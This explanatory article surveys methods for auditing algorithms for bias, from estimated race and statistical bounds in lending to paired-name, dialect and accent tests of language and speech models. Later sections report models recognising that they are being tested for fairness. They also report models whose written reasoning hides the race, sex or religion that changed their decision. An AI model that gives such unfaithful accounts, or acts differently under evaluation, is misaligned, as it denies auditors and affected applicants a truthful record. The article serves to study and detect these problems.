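Mixing alone shrinks every gap, as random errors do in the lending example. White voters are the largest group and pay the least, so white voters whom the software places in other groups lower those groups' average premiums. But the last column, which uses the real premiums, overstates the gap for black voters by 29% and understates it slightly for Asian and Hispanic voters.

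The gap for black voters grows because the software's errors depend on where voters live. For every 100 black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the average across all ZIP codes, the software's net overcount of black voters rose by about 22. The software is more likely to label a white voter "black" in a mostly black area, where the voter also faces a higher premium. The estimated label therefore tracks the premium more closely than actual race does.

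Controlling for other variables did not solve the problem. After the researchers allowed for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for black voters was $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by estimated race. For Asian voters, both figures were $1.18.

The study probably shows an unusually strong link between labelling errors and outcomes, because premiums in its data can differ only by ZIP code, age and sex. A real premium also depends on the driver's record and car. Still, Xin and colleagues review other studies with errors in both directions, which overstated disparities in some mortgage data and understated them in a study of loan approvals. They recommend treating a test based on estimated race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

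### Bounds on the true gap

An evaluator can also calculate the range of gaps that the data allow, without labelling anyone. In 2022, Kallus, Mao and Zhou treated this as a problem of combining two datasets. One contains decisions and details such as surname and address, and the other contains the same details and race. According to Xin and colleagues' summary, these data generally can't determine the gap exactly, but they set limits on it.

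Suppose the lender's applicants come from two districts. The lender knows how many people it approved in each district, and a census shows how many applicants from each are likely to be in group B, though nobody knows which ones.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| In group B | 400 | 1,600 |
| Approved | 6,140 | 1,160 |
| Fewest group B approvals possible | 0 | 760 |
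| Most group B approvals possible | 400 | 1,160 |

The lender refused 840 people in the south. Even if all of them were in group B, the other 760 members of the group must have received loans. In general, if a district has n applicants, of whom m are in the group and k received approval, then

the larger of 0 and m + k − n ≤ approvals in the group ≤ the smaller of m and k

Across both districts, the lender approved between 760 and 1,560 members of group B, a rate of 38% to 78%. The gap could therefore be anything from 43.75 points in favour of group A to 6.25 points in favour of group B. This range includes the actual gap of 25 points in favour of group A, but it is too wide to show which group is worse off. More informative details would narrow the range, and it would shrink to a single number if surname and address identified everyone's group with certainty.

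Assumptions can narrow the range too.

| Assumption | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| None | −6.25 to 43.75 points |
| Within each district, the lender approves group B no more often than group A | 14.1 to 43.75 points |
| Also, members of each group do no better in the south than in the north | 14.1 to 25 points |

The last range is narrow enough to be useful, but each assumption needs its own evidence. An evaluator who makes the first assumption is assuming much of what they are trying to find out, because it rules out group B doing better within a district.

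The probability-weighted method would give the lower limit, 14.1 points, as its estimate. In this example, the method assumes that the lender treats both groups alike within each district, so it misses any difference there. An evaluator who presented 14.1 points as the best estimate would understate the true gap by nearly half.

Elzayn and colleagues applied the same general approach to US tax audits in 2025 to find out whether the tax authority audited taxpayers of different races at different rates. Audit records, like approval records, don't reveal anyone's race, so they used bounds on the disparity instead of relying on a single estimate.

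### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues (2025) developed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), a method that produces one number instead of a range. According to Xin and colleagues, it uses BISG probabilities and corrects for the relationship between their errors and the outcome. McCartan and colleagues found that using uncorrected probabilities often makes disparities look too small.

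BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the same recorded characteristics. Under this assumption, a surname can be associated with loan approvals only through race, location or those characteristics. The basic logic is easiest to see in a single district with two equally common surnames.

| Surname | Share in group B | Approved |
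|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 60% |
| Second | 20% | 72% |

If a and b are the approval rates for groups A and B, and surname itself makes no difference, then

First surname: 0.2a + 0.8b = 60%

Second surname: 0.8a + 0.2b = 72%

The solution is an approval rate of 76% for group A and 56% for group B, a gap of 20 points. The probability-weighted method gives 69.6% and 62.4%, a gap of 7.2 points, because it assumes that people with the same surname have the same chance of approval whatever their group. The real method fits a statistical model to many surnames, places and other variables at once.

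The assumption would fail if loan officers saw applicants' names and treated unfamiliar ones with suspicion. It could also fail within a broad category such as "Asian", where surnames differ between communities with different incomes. Because BIRDiE starts from BISG probabilities, errors in the census tables or in BISG's assumptions can carry over into its results. BIRDiE is a good choice when the decision-maker never sees the name and the racial categories are fairly uniform, but an evaluator usually can't confirm either condition from the data alone.

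Others have tried to improve the probabilities. Xin and colleagues describe models that learn from neighbourhood data to correct BISG's errors, and an adjustment for BISG's tendency to undercount minorities. Evaluators need self-reported race for some people to check whether these corrections work for the population they are testing.

### When only some labels are missing

Many organisations know the sensitive attribute for only some people. Audits often recommend a method for reducing bias, and Tomar tested how much the missing data affects that recommendation.

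The experiment used US census survey records and four prediction tasks, including income and employment. For each task, Tomar split the data into training and test sets in 28 ways and repeated the process with five random seeds, numbers that fix the software's random choices. The audit compared ordinary training with four ways of reducing bias, such as weighting training cases differently or setting a separate decision threshold for each group. It then recommended one of the five options by a fixed rule, such as choosing the smallest gap in error rates among the options that lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

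Tomar ran the audit with everyone's race and sex available, then hid some or all of these labels and ran it again. Seven settings hid labels at random, leaving from 80% of them down to none. Three others hid labels more often for people outside one majority group. For comparison, Tomar repeated the audit with complete labels and a different seed.

| Comparison | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
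| Complete labels against missing labels, all settings | 37.3% |
| Complete labels against 80% of labels | 20.1% |
| Complete labels against no labels | 60.2% |
| Complete labels against a rerun with complete labels | 53.8% |

Hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the whole audit did, except when all the labels were hidden. That exception was mostly an artefact. Two of the methods have no effect without group labels, so they produced exactly the same model as ordinary training. The audit then chose between the identical models alphabetically and counted a different name as a changed recommendation. After Tomar treated identical models as one, the share of recommendations that changed with no labels fell from 60.2% to 43.7%.

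Tomar hid the race and sex labels only from the methods for reducing bias. The audit still used everyone's true race and sex to measure the gaps and choose between the options, which a real organisation with missing labels couldn't do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an audit can do without demographic data, or how badly missing labels distort the measured gaps.

The 53.8% baseline is also too high for a strict comparison. Changing the seed changed both the people selected from the data and the software's random choices, while the runs with missing labels kept the same people. Tomar acknowledges that a rerun on the same people would probably change the recommendation less often, and some of the missing-label settings might then exceed that lower baseline. The settings that hid labels unevenly all followed one simple pattern, so they don't cover cases such as people withholding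 their race because they expect a refusal.

The recommendations were unstable even with complete data, which is the more useful finding. If a rerun changes the advice more than half the time, an audit that reports only one run makes readers too confident in its results. Tomar proposes that audits publish the results of a rerun, the number of people whose group is unknown, and whether this information is missing more often for some groups than others. New York City's hiring law already requires published audits to give the number of people whose category is unknown, although its rules let auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

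### The privacy dispute

Collecting sensitive data creates a risk for the people it is meant to protect. A lender that records race to test its model could later use the data in decisions, lose it in a security breach or sell it. Xin and colleagues note that collection is often limited by legal bans, consumers' reluctance to provide such information and concerns about how companies would use it.

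European data protection authorities raised similar concerns about the Digital Omnibus in a joint opinion of January 2026. They supported its practical aims but insisted that it must not weaken fundamental rights, as Mondaq reports. According to the National Law Review, they also recommended that organisations use sensitive data to correct bias only when strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and with robust safeguards. The adopted text requires strict necessity for both the original and new users of the exception. But it also extends the exception to all kinds of AI systems, so many more organisations may now hold such data, and the safeguards depend on each of them following the rules.

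Lawmakers answered that detecting and correcting bias is itself a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. The regulation's preamble gives the example of a risk score for public permits that prevents some groups from obtaining a service. Refusing to record race also doesn't keep it out of a model whose other inputs act as proxies, so people may face discrimination that no one can prove.

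Estimating race avoids having to ask people for it, but the organisation then assigns a race to people who never disclosed one and may have deliberately withheld it. The North Carolina results show that these assignments will often be wrong. The organisation can reduce the intrusion by using probabilities instead of labels and discarding them once the group totals are complete, but people still have no choice about taking part.

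A trusted third party could hold the sensitive data instead. Xin and colleagues describe a UK government proposal for data intermediaries, which would link demographic records to a company's decisions and return only the test results, so the company would never learn any individual's race. They think this could be more transparent and statistically reliable than estimating race, though the intermediary would still need a lawful source of data and would be another possible target for a breach. In the EU, this arrangement would also have to comply with Article 4a's ban on access by other parties.

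Bounds can require even less personal information. The range for the two lending districts uses only the number of applicants and approvals in each district and the share of applicants in group B, so nobody has to record or estimate any individual's race. This protects privacy but leaves a wide range, from a small advantage for group B to a gap of nearly 44 points against it.

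## Checking models that read text or listen to speech

A language model that reads loan letters or résumés needs different tests from a model with three numerical inputs. Clues to an applicant's identity may be in a name, a pronoun, a college or the style of writing, rather than in a column for sex or neighbourhood that an evaluator could shuffle or compare with group membership. The same model can also do many tasks, and a fair result on one may not carry over to another. Many of these tasks have no correct answer to score against, so evaluators can often compare only selection rates, as in the study of the hiring vendor pymetrics.

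### Tasks with a correct answer

Transcription does have a correct answer, so evaluators can split its errors by group. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The table shows results for four of the nine speech recognisers in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026).

| Speech recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers |
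|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Whisper has the smallest gap in error rate between black and white speakers, but Qwen3-ASR makes fewer errors for both groups. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would choose Whisper, even though it makes more errors for black speakers.

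A larger model can be more accurate for some accents and less accurate for others. On a separate set of recordings, going from the medium-sized Whisper to the large one lowered the word error rate for US accents from 8.8% to 7.5% but raised it for Indian accents from 13.2% to 19.0%.

Some newer models answer spoken questions directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) measured how often two of them answered correctly.

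| Speaker's accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The largest gaps are 5.7 and 4.8 percentage points. Both models gave wrong answers almost twice as often to speakers with a Mandarin accent as to speakers with a General American accent.

### The paired-input test

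When there is no correct answer, an evaluator can check whether the output changes with the person's apparent identity. Economists developed this test for human employers. In a well-known experiment from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names. For a language model, the test works as follows:

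1. Collect realistic documents and remove anything that reveals who wrote them.
2. Make two copies of each document and add a different name, pronoun or other cue to each copy. Use many names, because any single name may also suggest a certain income or education.
3. Give the model each copy separately, with the same instructions, and record its decisions.
4. Count the pairs in which the two decisions differ, and note which version the model favoured.
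5. Send some documents twice without changing them, to find out how often decisions change for no reason.

The evaluator assigns the groups, so the test doesn't require anyone's real race or sex.

Suppose the invented lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters. It tests the model on 1,000 letters, running each letter twice, first with a name typical of group A and then with a name typical of group B.

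| | Approved with a group B name | Refused with a group B name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with a group A name | 700 | 45 |
| Refused with a group A name | 25 | 230 |

The approval rates are 74.5% with group A names and 72.5% with group B names, a gap of two points. It comes entirely from the 70 letters for which the decision changed. If the name made no difference, those changes should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

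χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. With 45 and 25, the result is 5.2, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the two sets of 1,000 letters had come from different people, the ordinary z-test would give about 1.0, which is not significant.

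The gap in approval rates can also hide an effect of the name. If 35 decisions had changed in each direction, the approval rates would be equal, yet 7% of decisions would have changed with the name. Comparing that 7% with the results for the unchanged letters from step 5 would show whether it is more than the model's normal inconsistency.

### Conflicting results for résumés

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models, using real job postings and invented candidates. Each model decided whether to advance a candidate to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, advanced only the candidate with the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the candidate with the black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (χ² ≈ 186). Because several pairs used the same job posting, the researchers also checked the results by resampling whole postings,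 and their conclusions did not change.

No later model significantly favoured white or male candidates, and most of them favoured black or female candidates. In the table, a positive number means the model favoured white or male candidates.

| Model | White rate minus black rate | Male rate minus female rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 points |
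| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

A small Llama model had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of black candidates. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the original bias. The results fit that explanation, but the study didn't test any training method and included only one model from before 2024.

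A model's bias can reverse when the task changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and told the models to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. All ten combinations of model and role produced higher average estimates for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. An employer could therefore use a model that is more likely to recommend women for interviews but estimates lower salaries for them.

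Part of the salary gap comes from how Keita and colleagues wrote the résumés. Male versions contained words such as "decisive", and female versions contained words such as "empathetic". The researchers separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns by testing four of the models on 300 résumés. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

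The study's racial comparisons are harder to interpret. When the researchers asked four models to identify each résumé's intended group, the models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic versions. They recognised only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones, and when they failed, they usually answered that they couldn't tell. A model can't treat applicants differently for being white if it doesn't identify them as white, so researchers should run this check before comparing groups.

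### How the test itself affects the result

Simple prompts can make a model look fairer than it would be in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés along with instructions not to discriminate. In a simple test, four open models showed racial gaps of less than two points. When the researchers added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of black candidates.

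Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given a description of Meta and asked for a yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. An employer can't assume that a result from one prompt will hold for another.

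Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When four candidates had identical records and names from different racial groups, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

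A tie between otherwise identical candidates is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, because the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the candidates records of varying quality, balanced so that each racial group had equally strong records overall. The models' output then identified it as a fairness test, without prompting, only 2% of the time.

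None of the study's 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the rate for black names minus the rate for white names was −0.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.2). Being at the top of a list raised a candidate's ranking by about 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any measured effect of race on rankings. A forced choice between identical candidates could therefore show apparent racial bias if one group's names came first more often.

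This is encouraging evidence about newer models, but Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran also had only 12 records for each type of decision. To test how small a bias they could detect, they added known biases to the rankings of emergency patients. They reliably detected a disparity of 0.5 standard deviations, but not one of 0.1.

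Their study nearly produced a false result. When the researchers reworded the instructions, black candidates' scores appeared to fall by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the black and white names had been attached to different applications. The effect shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same applications.

### What changing a name misses

A name test can't detect bias that works through the rest of the document. Suppose the lender's language model scores formal writing higher, and members of group B tend to write less formally. Swapping the names would not change the model's decisions, even though it would refuse more people from group B. Similarly, importance scores miss proxies for an omitted attribute.

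This example is realistic. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loan applications more often when the text was more formal, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The name of a college can also suggest a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Several models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

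Comparing two names also doesn't show whether one name helped or the other hurt. *Fairness Is Not Enough* included résumés with no name, which revealed two effects that comparing only male and female names would have missed. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate lower scores with either a male or a female name than with none, and one Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate higher scores with either.

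### Changing a dialect or an accent

To test for dialect bias, an evaluator rewrites the same message in several varieties of a language. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji did this with 260 groups of sentences, each with versions in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). The researchers had ten open models assess the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and measured how strongly the models associated each dialect with words such as "reliable" or "shady".

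Earlier work compared only the two American varieties, so it couldn't separate a reaction to race from a reaction to a dialect's prestige. Adding two Nigerian varieties of different prestige helps separate them. The researchers found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that only the dialect can explain a difference, because the four versions mean the same thing. That claim is a little too strong, because rewriting a sentence also changes its length and rhythm, and Keita and colleagues cite research in which edits unrelated to identity changed models' answers.

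Voice-cloning software can produce the same words in different accents. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech models with six accents. In head-to-head comparisons, answers for speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. In LFM2-Audio, the model with the clearest differences, answers for the Southern British accent scored highest for helpfulness, averaging 0.59 points more than those for the Eastern European accent.

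The answers remained equally polite, and 88% of comparisons for respectfulness were ties, so a user would have little reason to suspect a worse answer. But the result depended on the scoring method. When a language model instead picked the best and worst answers from each set, it chose the answer to the Eastern European accent as the worst in 52 of 238 sets. Chance would give about 40, and no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

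Accent bias also varies by task. Using recordings of 24 real speakers, *VIBE* (2026) found the largest differences between accents when models gave advice (an average score of 8.25 on its measure of bias) and the smallest when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). A developer who tested only candidate reviews would therefore have underestimated the models' bias on other tasks. The models' ranking from most to least biased was similar on another set of recordings.

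### Scoring individual words

A paired test shows that a cue changes the output. Developers who also want to know which parts of a document the model relied on can use word-level attribution, which scores each word in a text with methods such as LIME.

The known limits of attribution are harder to avoid with text, because a document often repeats the same clue. If a letter contains "she", "my husband" and "maternity leave", the model can still infer the writer's sex when any one of them is removed. Each clue may then receive a low score, even if removing all three would reverse the decision.

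A high attribution score doesn't show that a word decided the outcome either. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this on the tabular Adult census data, treating a prediction of high income as a successful job application. One measure was the share of each decision's total attribution that came from sex, race and age. The other was how much the model's score changed when those attributes were replaced with the values for the favoured groups.

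Barach then checked how well each measure identified decisions that the replacement would reverse. The attribution share had an AUROC of 0.265, worse than guessing, while the change in score had an AUROC of 0.963. The attribution share fails because it ignores the decision threshold. An applicant far below the threshold may have a high share but be rejected with or without the replacement, while a small effect can reverse the decision for someone close to the threshold. The change in score was almost bound to do well, because the same replacement determined which decisions counted as reversed.

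### The model's stated reasons

Unlike most models that use tables, a language model can write out its reasoning before giving a decision. An evaluator could read this text for signs of bias, but the text may omit a factor that changed the decision.

Karvonen and Marks looked for such omissions in a test where Claude 4 Sonnet chose black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. For the 63 résumés where the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, the model's stated reasoning never acknowledged either. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o also found no mention of race or sex in the explanations of three other models.

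Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for unmentioned factors. Their software works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect a decision.
2. It rewrites many other applications to add or remove each factor.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the factor matters.
4. A second language model reads the stated reasoning for the changed decisions. The software discards any factor that more than 30% of the responses cite.

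The researchers applied this to seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 points more often than for others with the same finances. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed, and otherwise described the same level of debt as acceptable in one version and too high in the other. The search also found factors nobody had named in advance, such as a preference for Spanish speakers in a job whose description didn't mention languages.

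The software keeps only factors that the models' reasoning rarely mentions, so these figures don't show how often models omit important factors in general. It discarded many others, such as how near a candidate lived to the job, because they appeared openly in the reasoning. To test the software, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favour or penalise certain applicants. The software detected 85% of these biases, so finding none is useful evidence but doesn't prove that a model is unbiased.

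Models' responses also differ in how much they reveal. For one race-related factor, race was mentioned in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. But mentioning race doesn't prove that it affected the decision. In loan cases, Grok's responses described demographic details as irrelevant, and only a paired test can show whether that is true.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for demographic information in its activations, the lists of numbers it calculates while reading each piece of text. As with medical images, finding the information doesn't show that the model uses it. A stronger test is to alter that information and check whether the model's decisions change.

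To do this for race, Karvonen and Marks collected activations from text about black people and text about white people, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, u, along which the model appears to represent race. They then moved every activation, v, to a neutral point on that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2, so an activation at 2.8 moves to 2. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both changes throughout the model as it read each résumé.

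In four open models, this change reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the change also worked on real résumés and on bias caused by the applicant's college. This is good evidence that the models' information about race and gender was affecting their decisions, and that they represented race similarly whether they inferred it from a name or a college.

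The method may not work everywhere. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase racial information from two smaller models. It roughly halved the bias but worked poorly on differently worded prompts. The method can also damage a model's other abilities. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet can run paired tests but can't make this repair.
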